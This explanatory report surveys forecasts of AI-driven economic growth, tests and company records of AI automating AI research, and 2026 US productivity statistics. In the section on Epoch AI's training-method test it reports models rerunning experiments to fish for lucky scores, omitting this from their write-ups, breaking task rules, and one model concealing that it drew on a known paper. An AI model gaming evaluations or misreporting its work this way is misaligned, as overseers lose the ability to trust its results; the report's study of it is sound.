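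Jones still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, but over 30 years instead of five. He cites self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles. He also cites radiologists. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them, yet there are now more radiologists and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

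A lopsided takeoff could bring some of its dangers well before most of its benefits. Production depends on every essential task, including the slow ones, but disrupting just one can be enough to cause serious harm. Jones gives the example of someone using AI that is superhuman at software to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) looks only as far as 2030. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic. Charles Jones worked on both this model and the earlier one, so the two models are not fully independent. The newer model sets σ at 0.5 and divides workers into two groups. In the model, AI can affect the work of managers, professionals, salespeople and office staff, who make up 62% of US workers. It doesn't directly affect the work of everyone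 else, such as electricians and construction workers.

The direct gain in TFP is approximately the product of four numbers: labor's share of income, the share of tasks AI can affect, the share of that work people actually do with AI, and the productivity gain when they use it. In the middle scenario, that is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3% (the 0.45 is in logarithms and corresponds to a 57% gain). Far more capable AI would not increase the direct gain in TFP until people used it.

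| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | about 120% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
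| Pay in other jobs compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +34% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. As cognitive work becomes cheap, the weak-link physical tasks become relatively scarce, and the rows on pay show wages for physical work rising by a third in the extreme scenario. An office worker who loses a job would have good reason to retrain as an electrician, but retraining takes time, and nearly 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed in that scenario.

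More than half of the GDP gain in the middle scenario comes from capital deepening, because AI needs chips and buildings to do the work it takes over from people. This need for capital makes the extreme scenario's timetable hard to believe. In that scenario, the capital stock in 2030 is 56% larger than it would be without AI. Capital in the model is normally worth about three and a half years of GDP, so the country would have to build or import additional capital worth almost two years of GDP in less than four years. Gross investment in the United States is normally around a fifth of GDP a year.

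Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume capital grows more easily than historical saving rates suggest. They argue that much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which investors around the world can finance and companies can build in a year or two. If capital responds only a third as strongly to higher returns, the extreme GDP gain falls from 32% to 21%.

Faster research raises labor productivity surprisingly little by 2030, by less than 1% in all three scenarios and only 0.6% in the extreme one. Research in this model uses the same mix of cognitive and physical work as the rest of the economy, so physical tasks hold it back just as much. When AI makes the economy a third larger, research effort also grows by about a third. That would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10%, but most of the gain would take decades to arrive.

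This is a reasonable picture of research in medicine or agriculture, where someone has to treat patients or grow crops, but it fits AI research much less well because that work is mostly digital. The model also leaves out any effect of research on AI's abilities. The choice of scenario fixes those abilities for 2030 in advance, so the model can't produce an intelligence explosion or meet Davidson and colleagues' explosion condition. It leaves out rapid progress in robotics too, which is largely why it stops at 2030. Korinek and colleagues therefore call their estimate for research a likely lower bound.

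The "extreme" scenario is also mild by the standards of some forecasters. In it, AI does a little less than half of today's cognitive work at the start of 2030, while Lifland and colleagues think that AI *able* to do all white-collar work could well exist before 2028. The scenario and the forecast could both be right if employers took several years to adopt such AI.

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs. The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40% of what it could do. Views varied widely, with about 30% thinking AI would save no time even on tasks that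 suited it and 40% thinking it would never make a Nobel-level discovery.

Running each person's answers through the model gives a median GDP gain of 8.6% by 2030, close to the substantial scenario. For half of the respondents, the gain was between 3% and 19%. Nobody was asked about GDP, so these figures aren't quite a public forecast of growth. Only 3,259 people answered enough questions to be included, and all the remaining settings came from the substantial scenario, which may have pulled the results toward it. The survey does show that ordinary Americans can expect very capable AI and still give answers that imply growth of about 5%.

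### What double-digit growth would require

Moll and Imas accept that explosive growth is possible in theory. They can produce it in a model that economists teach to undergraduates, simply by letting machines replace labor so that a shortage of workers no longer limits output. Their objection is that such models depend on five assumptions, all of which would have to hold:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy. Automating offices but not building sites would leave many weak links.
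2. People keep spending heavily on whatever machines produce. If legal advice becomes almost free, households may put the savings into rent or child care, where land is scarce or parents want a human. Growth then depends on those slower sectors.
3. Someone can buy the output, and firms invest to produce it. A company has little reason to build a factory if its customers have lost their wages.
4. AI doesn't cause cyberattacks that destroy a large amount of economic value.
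5. AI makes technology advance explosively by automating research and development.

The second assumption depends on more than what AI can do. Even if robots could perform concerts and teach kindergarten, many people might still prefer to pay a person. Spending would shift toward those services as everything else got cheaper, and their slow improvement would hold down measured growth. People could still be much better off, since they would also have the cheap goods.

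The fifth assumption is less clearly necessary, since Trammell and Korinek found that fully automating production could be enough on its own. Research would help create the robots for that, but this is a smaller requirement than explosive progress in every kind of technology.

Moll and Imas have bet money that US real GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. The bet is safer than their claim that growth above 10% is extremely unlikely, since they would still win if the economy grew 12% a year in the early 2030s. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, growth is already around 15% by the start of 2030, so Moll and Imas could well lose.

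### Outrunning the weak links

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement over growth to weak links, which economists consider a serious constraint. One of the optimists' several answers is that σ could change, since it reflects the production methods people know about today. A builder who can't find electricians can do little except wait or pay more. With better designs, the builder might order wall panels wired in a factory and need far fewer electricians on site. If AI found enough methods like this, scarce tasks would become easier to avoid and σ would rise.

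Jones and Tonetti treat new methods differently. In their model, a tractor with satellite guidance makes tilling more productive, but tilling remains essential. The history of computing supports them to some extent. Engineers had decades to find ways to replace other things with cheap computing, yet computing's share of income fell after 2000. But human engineers are slow, and Korinek and colleagues note that published estimates of σ range from below 1 to above 1. The possibility of a higher σ is a good reason to distrust any single forecast, but little reason to expect σ to rise within a few years.

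A stronger answer, which Davidson and colleagues also give, is that automation could happen fast enough to outweigh the drag from weak links. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* argues that automation in under ten years could make growth surge even if some work still needed people. The GATE simulation in Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* includes weak links, with σ at about 0.6, but still produces growth above 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires automating 50–70% of tasks.

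The earlier formula helps explain how both sides can accept weak links and still disagree so much about growth. With σ at 0.6, infinite productivity in 30% of tasks would multiply output by about 2.5 once the freed workers and machines moved to the remaining tasks. That would add about 3 percentage points a year to growth if it happened over 30 years, and almost 20 if it happened over five. Weak links limit how much output can rise at a given level of automation, but they don't determine how quickly the economy reaches that limit.

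For 20% growth, though, almost everything else would have to change just as fast. Displaced workers would need to find and learn new jobs within those five years, and companies would need to build the machines. If AI excelled at only a few tasks, or if workers stayed unemployed, the surge would be much smaller. Unless AI kept taking over new tasks, growth would slow again when output reached the ceiling.

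Past rates of automation give little support for such speed. If 2% of the remaining human tasks were automated each year, the human share would take about 32 years to fall from 19% to 10%. At 20% a year, it would take a little over three. So Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario follows largely from assuming that automation will continue at about its past pace, and the critics' best argument is that it will go faster.

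Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) makes this argument in detail and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest case. Earlier machines each did a narrow job, so automating a new task meant inventing a new machine, but AI systems can increasingly apply what they learn on one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of that change. Bayesian Investor expects AI and robots to outperform people by about 2030 at every task that growth requires, including some that Jones and Tonetti expect people to do for decades, such as rewiring an old building.

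If that happened, σ between human and machine tasks would no longer matter much, because firms could build more machines to do the slow tasks instead of relying on a limited number of people. Energy and other physical inputs would still limit growth, but those limits might be much looser. Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's own model when machines can do everything. The blogger thinks nearly all of the disagreement with Jones is about when robots will become as capable as an ordinary human worker.

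The evidence for 2030 is thin. The blogger relies partly on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, which cover software and research work, and assumes that the trend also holds for physical tasks. Robots have learned some delicate skills in laboratories, and the blogger argues that ordinary hardware engineering is now the main obstacle. That may be right, but such engineering is often slow. Capable robots would also be scarce at first, even if production of humanoids kept growing at its recent pace.

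## Tests and company records of AI doing AI research

The argument about weak links depends largely on how soon AI can take over the tasks people still do. People have started to measure this closely in AI research. Outside researchers have given AI systems research problems and graded the results, and AI companies have published records of their own progress or shown them to inspectors. AI has mostly failed the tests, but the companies' records suggest it is already speeding up research a great deal.

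### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether AI can invent something new in machine learning. Epoch AI chose a recent paper on self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It then gave the same kind of problem to two models that had never seen the paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Each had to invent a method that would improve a language model after its main training by more than a strong existing method does.

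Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. The models had to think of ideas, write the code, run experiments, analyze the results and decide when to stop. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, while Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35%, but it also made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar running times and excluded gains from breaking the task's rules. Even that small gain seems to have come from older methods Sol already had access to.

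Both models also exaggerated their results. When they failed to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance, which can make a useless method look good. If chance moves scores by about one point, the best of ten runs will on average score about a point and a half too high. Both models acknowledged this in their notes, where Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up barely mentioned the reruns, and Sol's left them out. A company using such a researcher would need people to check every result, which would use up part of the time it saved.

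OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models before Epoch AI finished its write-up, but those models' scores are hard to interpret because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial copy of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its account, though it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 couldn't match the original score even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. These later runs are weak evidence about the models' ability to invent methods, but they show that the models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one.

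The comparison with SDPO is demanding because Epoch AI picked a paper whose idea had worked. Most human researchers with the same budget would probably also fail to invent anything as good. One training method is also a very small sample of AI research. The test is good evidence that these models couldn't replace a successful research team in mid-2026, but it doesn't measure how much they could help one.

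### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried to avoid the problem of models having already seen the answer. They gave an AI agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and asked each paper's authors to grade the agent's work. They call this a "shadow evaluation".

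The agents did all the engineering needed to build and run the experiments, but the original authors, who are experts on the same question, rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study, argues that the usual benchmarks miss this weakness in research because they test narrow tasks with easily checked answers.

Chan and colleagues cite a more encouraging result, in which an automated system wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a major conference. Kirgis and colleagues distrust such evidence because reviewers are overworked and their decisions are partly random. An author who has spent months on a question is much more likely to notice a weak experiment. But that author also knows whose work they are grading and may prefer the original paper's approach. Two papers are too few to show how often agents would succeed on other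 questions.

### How much faster developers work

An AI system that can't finish a research project alone may still save researchers a lot of time. The most reliable way to measure this is a randomized trial, in which people may use AI only on randomly chosen tasks. Otherwise, they might use it mostly on easy tasks, which would make it look more helpful than it is.

The best-known trial is METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, in which developers worked on software projects they already knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

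That result is now out of date, because the tools of early 2025 could do much less than today's agents. By February 2026, METR (2026) had newer data that pointed toward a speed-up. But many developers had kept tasks out of the experiment that they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helped most with those tasks, so the new figures likely understate the speed-up. Such comparisons get harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people are willing to work without it.

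The lesson about people's beliefs has held up better. AI companies often ask their staff how much faster AI makes them, and wunan, a user of the forum LessWrong, discusses one survey in which the heaviest users at Anthropic estimated a median speedup of twofold and a mean above threefold. wunan didn't believe these estimates, citing the 2025 trial. METR (2026) reached a similar judgment about a survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and objected to its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Developers could be right about today's much better tools, but their estimates alone are weak evidence.

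### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR later took a closer look at Anthropic, with a team equivalent to two or three full-time people spending mid-August to late October 2026 at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team studied internal data on test scores, training computing, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

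Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a guide to the method, explains that the index can score a model that has taken only some of its tests. The index works somewhat like a chess rating system. A model scores higher for passing tests that other models fail, and a test counts as harder if only strong models pass it. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal.

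METR then fitted two straight lines to the scores over time, one before October 2025 and one after, and divided the second slope by the first.

| Comparison | Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

A figure of 1.9 means that Anthropic made almost two years of progress, at its earlier pace, in one year. METR gave two possible reasons why the estimate for all developers is lower. The index may have underestimated Anthropic's older models, in which case the true acceleration is smaller than 1.9. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

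Unreleased models have a large effect on the result. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one sudden jump, with the Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. The newer internal models make that explanation much harder to defend. Outsiders can't try those models, so they have to trust Anthropic's scores and METR's interpretation of them.

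Another weakness is that the measure, a ratio of two slopes, is meaningful only if a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as one lower down. This is not easy to verify because hard tests differ from easy ones in more than difficulty. The index also covers mostly well-specified tasks with clear answers, which is why METR limited its conclusion to such tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

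METR was confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It was much less certain of its guess that AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up, and it thought other factors had probably contributed to the start of the acceleration in late 2025. The public can't check the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers".

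That reason is plausible, because details of what makes training more efficient would help a competitor. METR was at least able to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and to publish a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. But METR warns that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so it might not settle the question. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also removed the analysis behind METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would stop further acceleration over the next year.

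An earlier episode shows why outside inspection is still useful. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

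METR's staff also had no obvious bias toward finding a large effect. Mowshowitz notes that they hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A doubling is therefore the best estimate from the public evidence, though a much smaller acceleration would also fit.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

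If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic assessment, explains why in a personal essay, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Models improve through better software and more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If computing still contributes one unit, software must contribute three to double the total from two units to four. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace would require software progress to speed up roughly two to three times, after allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

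Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally and can partly replace each other, software progress rises with the square root of labor. Doubling progress then takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labor required keeps growing. Cotra estimates about tenfold, with much uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

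A tenfold gain in this sense is more than having ten times as many employees, because a large team has to divide up the work and share what it learns. Cotra compares it to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside.

The calculation would fail if researchers could do little without more experiments. In the earlier example with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of one half, even unlimited labor only doubled research effort, so it couldn't triple the pace of software progress. METR's estimate is therefore some evidence that experiments don't limit research that tightly, unless Anthropic also greatly increased the computing it uses for them. The evidence is weak because the true acceleration could be as low as 1.3. Software progress would then need to rise only 1.6-fold in Cotra's example, which is possible even when experiments severely limit research.

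### Who does the work

Anthropic has published figures that seem more direct. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

The second figure is more relevant to an intelligence explosion because it counts work that AI did mostly by itself. It rose from 1% to 26% in five months, and some forecasters have extended the trend to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. But the first 26% of the work is likely to be the easiest to hand over, so the rise may slow.

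Arvind Narayanan, who also worked on the study by Kirgis and colleagues, objects that delegating tasks to AI is different from making faster progress. A manager who delegates everything still has to decide what is worth doing and check whether the work was done well. If agents write five times as much code but most of it tests ideas that don't work, AI's share of the work goes up but progress may hardly change.

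A reader of Redwood Research's blog makes a related criticism of such figures, arguing that AI changes what work a company does. Once code is nearly free, engineers ask for charts, test programs and small tools that nobody would have paid a person to write. AI then does most of a much larger amount of work, some of which has little value. A commenter discussing an essay by Thomas Kwa of METR describes a similar change in product development, where the commenter's team can test more ideas than before but finds good ones about as often, so the main gain is that each test costs less.

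According to the same discussion, if a researcher spends half the week writing code and half deciding what to write, and each piece of code needs as much thought as before, instant coding can at most double the output. If the amount of code rises by much more than that, either people are thinking less about each piece or AI is doing some of the thinking.

Anthropic's 26% is too small to account by itself for the speed-up that Cotra calculates. If AI took over 26% of the hours that staff used to work, and supervising it took no time, the same people could do about 1.35 times as much. A fourfold gain would require freeing three-quarters of their time, and a tenfold gain nine-tenths. So either AI also greatly speeds up the other 74%, which is possible given how much of the code it writes, or METR's central estimate is too high.

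### OpenAI's record of pretraining

OpenAI has released a different kind of record, its models' scores on predicting text. Language models learn to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing during pretraining, the first and largest stage of building them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from this stage and that companies should track how well their models predict. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores as a first step, even though they help competitors see where the company stands.

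The score is *log-perplexity*, also called loss. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score zero. Turning the average back into a probability, $e^{-L}$, gives the typical chance that the model assigned to the right token. The table uses the values that overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists, and assumes that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

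| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Small differences in score matter because much of any text is easy to predict, and the remaining gains come from passages where the model has to understand something difficult. Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score, so OpenAI's expectation for the next level is a guess.

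*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the loss of 13 OpenAI models on the same set of code, taken from OpenAI's own software and kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

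Raschka (2026) argues in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the record confirms pretraining still has room to improve. The record doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration. Larger models also usually predict better, and GPT-4.5 had a low loss for its time mainly because of its size. Linking the drop in loss to automated research would require knowing how much compute went into each model and which improvements came from AI.

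The score also covers only part of what makes a model useful. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores even though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. The large gains between them came mostly from training after pretraining, including the training that taught models to reason step by step. If AI overall made fast progress even when pretraining was slow to improve, a sevenfold acceleration in pretraining doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times as fast.

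OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may make scores from before and after the change hard to compare. But that change happened well before 2026, so it can't easily explain a break in February of that year. The set of code is also small, and Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it.

### Twelve minutes or 27 hours

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks benchmarks give a badly misleading picture of research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's task lengths with data OpenAI and Google have published about AI's work inside those companies. The forecasts and the company data use the same kind of measure: how long a human would take to do tasks that AI completes 80% of the time.

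An extrapolation from benchmark scores puts the best models at 26.7 hours on September 1, 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Part of the gap comes from comparing the best models anywhere with the ones these companies used. When Naam compares the same models, the benchmark forecasts are still 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. The forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario is more than 110 times too high for both. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

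Naam's explanation is that benchmark designers need tasks that a computer can grade. Real requests are often vague, depend on unwritten knowledge, or have no clear end point. METR has acknowledged the problem. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, its researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

The comparison is a strong reason not to read "a 27-hour task" as a description of a normal day at work, but critics told Naam that some of the tasks behind the internal figures may be impossible. If one request in ten can't succeed because a file is missing or the instructions make no sense, AI has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If one in five is impossible, it has to complete all the rest, however long they are. A few impossible requests can therefore make the task length at which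 AI succeeds 80% of the time very short. Employees may also give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hide some of its progress.

Naam uses almost no Anthropic data, because the company hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Some critics suggest that Anthropic is far ahead. If so, the reported 12 minutes at OpenAI and the reported doubling at Anthropic could both be accurate.

### Why AI can fail the tests and still speed up research

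The tests measure whether AI can complete a research project alone, whereas the company records show how fast people and AI improve models together. A model that never produces a good research idea could score close to zero on Epoch AI's test and still be extremely useful to a researcher who has good ideas. If writing code and running experiments used to take three-quarters of the researcher's time and AI now does both almost instantly, the researcher can pursue four times as many ideas. The study by Kirgis and colleagues fits this account, since its agents managed the engineering but produced research that disappointed the experts.

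Companies also have better tools than outside testers. They keep their newest models private for a while, and Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that they use AI with about 10,000 times as much computing power as the public can. Anthropic can easily afford to give a model 3,000 GPU-hours, which would be expensive for a nonprofit. The models in Epoch AI's main test were also older than some that METR counted, and models are improving so quickly that a few months make a large difference.

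These differences explain much, but not all, of the conflict. Chan and colleagues mention that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days, so even a recent model with good access has clear gaps. As long as people have to fill those gaps, research can become several times faster without an intelligence explosion. An explosion would require AI to take over most of the remaining work and the returns to research effort (r) to stay above 1.

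Epoch AI has proposed a way to follow those gaps more closely. It divided the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated how far today's AI automates each one, on a scale from 0 to 5. The ratings are judgments, and Epoch AI expects to have missed some tasks. But if a company updated such a list regularly, the lowest ratings would be more informative than the average, because they would show which tasks are most likely to hold back the rest.

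## Economic statistics and surveys of AI's effect so far

If AI doubled the pace of progress at one leading company, national statistics would barely change, because very few people do AI research. The statistics are more useful for checking whether AI has started raising output elsewhere, and so far that effect is hard to find. US productivity is growing at about its usual pace, most workers don't use AI every day, and AI shows up in GDP most clearly through company spending on data centers.

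### Output and productivity in 2026

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, revised up from a first estimate of 3.4%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The bureau's total of the incomes that people and companies earn from production grew 4.4%, so the strong GDP figure probably isn't due to a quirk in one data source.

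One strong quarter of GDP growth still means little. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows that quarterly growth varied between 0.1% and 4% during 2025. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, cites a running estimate of 2.9% for the last quarter of 2026.

Labor productivity is a better guide to whether AI helps people work. It grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent from third quarter 2025*. The quarterly figures are again erratic. Quartz (2026) reports an annual rate of 0.3% for the first quarter, down from BLS's first estimate of 0.8%. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives 3.6% for the third quarter, but 0.3% in manufacturing. BLS published those figures before BEA raised its GDP estimate, so the 3.6% may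 rise too.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes total factor productivity (TFP) for the whole economy only once a year. Its preliminary estimate of TFP growth in 2025 is 0.8%, about half the 1.5% of 2024.

| Measure | Latest growth | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | 4.3% (third quarter of 2026, annual rate) | 3.1% since 1947 |
| Labor productivity | 2.1% (year to the third quarter of 2026) | 2.0% since 1987 |
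| TFP | 0.8% (2025) | 0.9% since 1987 |

AI could still be having some effect. TFP growth changed by 0.7 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, so a contribution of 0.2 or 0.3 points would be too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Other changes can also look like an AI effect. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out that tighter immigration policy has removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is fairly low. Their departure raises average output per worker even if nobody becomes more productive.

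### Growth from building data centers

Data centers add to GDP as soon as companies build them. Growth from using AI comes later and in other parts of the economy, for example when an insurer handles more claims with the same staff or a builder finishes a house sooner.

Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that in the first estimate for the third quarter, investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% and software investment at 9.6%, while investment in housing fell at a rate of 3.3%. Rainey blames data centers for squeezing out home building, though high interest rates have also hurt housing. If Rainey is right, the AI boom is both outpacing and slowing the production of housing, an ordinary good that people badly want.

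But much of this spending doesn't raise US output. When a company imports a $30,000 chip, investment rises by $30,000, but BEA subtracts the same amount as an import, so GDP doesn't change. Niu (2026), a report from the Chinese news agency Cailian Press, says that trade reduced third-quarter growth by 3.21 percentage points. That figure covers all trade, but the report links it closely to chips and servers from Asia and Mexico. James Hamilton, in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), therefore calls AI investment's net contribution to GDP "more modest" than its gross contribution.

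The Economist reports a much-quoted estimate by Jason Furman of Harvard that about 90% of US growth in the first half of 2025 came from spending on data centers and related investment. This estimate has the same problem if it includes imported equipment in full, because it then overstates how much that investment added to growth. The Economist also cites San Francisco Fed research that found underlying productivity gains close to zero after removing the effect of such investment. Together, these estimates suggest that AI raised output in 2025 mostly because companies were spending money to build it.

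Growth was broader in the third quarter of 2026. Consumer spending, which is about two-thirds of GDP, grew at a rate of 4.2% in the revised figures and so contributed nearly 3 percentage points to GDP growth. People bought more cars, furniture, health care and restaurant meals. AI may have contributed to some of this too, because Niu attributes much of the spending to wealthy households whose shares had gained value. But spending stock market gains on cars doesn't make car factories more productive.

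### How much people use AI at work

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% used it daily. Gallup's 53% is compatible with the lower Census figure because a count of businesses gives a small plumbing company the same weight as a large bank, and because some people use AI at work on their own initiative.

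AI's effect on output depends more on how much of their work people do with it than on how many people have tried it. The Economist cites an estimate that generative AI was involved in 5.7% of all US work hours in mid-2025, up from 4.1% in late 2024. The share is probably higher now, since agents can work on a task for hours and more people use AI.

The Economist combines that estimate with a review of real workplaces, which found that AI raised productivity by 15–30% on average. If AI makes an extra 1.6% of working hours that much more productive, it would add about 0.25–0.5 percentage points to productivity growth. The Economist considers this too generous, because it assumes that people put all the time they save to good use and that nobody has to fix poor AI output.

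Extending the same multiplication gives a sense of how far today's kind of help could go.

| Share of work hours that involve AI | Output gain if AI adds 15% | Output gain if AI adds 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 3% | 6% |
| 50% | 7.5% | 15% |
| 100% | 15% | 30% |

Even the gain in the bottom row, spread over ten years, would add only 1.4–2.7% a year. Much faster growth would require AI to do far more in each hour a person spends, or to do work that takes no human time.

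Companies report few financial gains so far. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. The Economist cites a separate study in which nine out of ten senior managers saw no measurable improvement in labor productivity. Profit is a poor measure of AI's usefulness, because competition may force companies to pass their savings on to customers. But if AI were transforming ordinary business, the McKinsey share would probably be rising.

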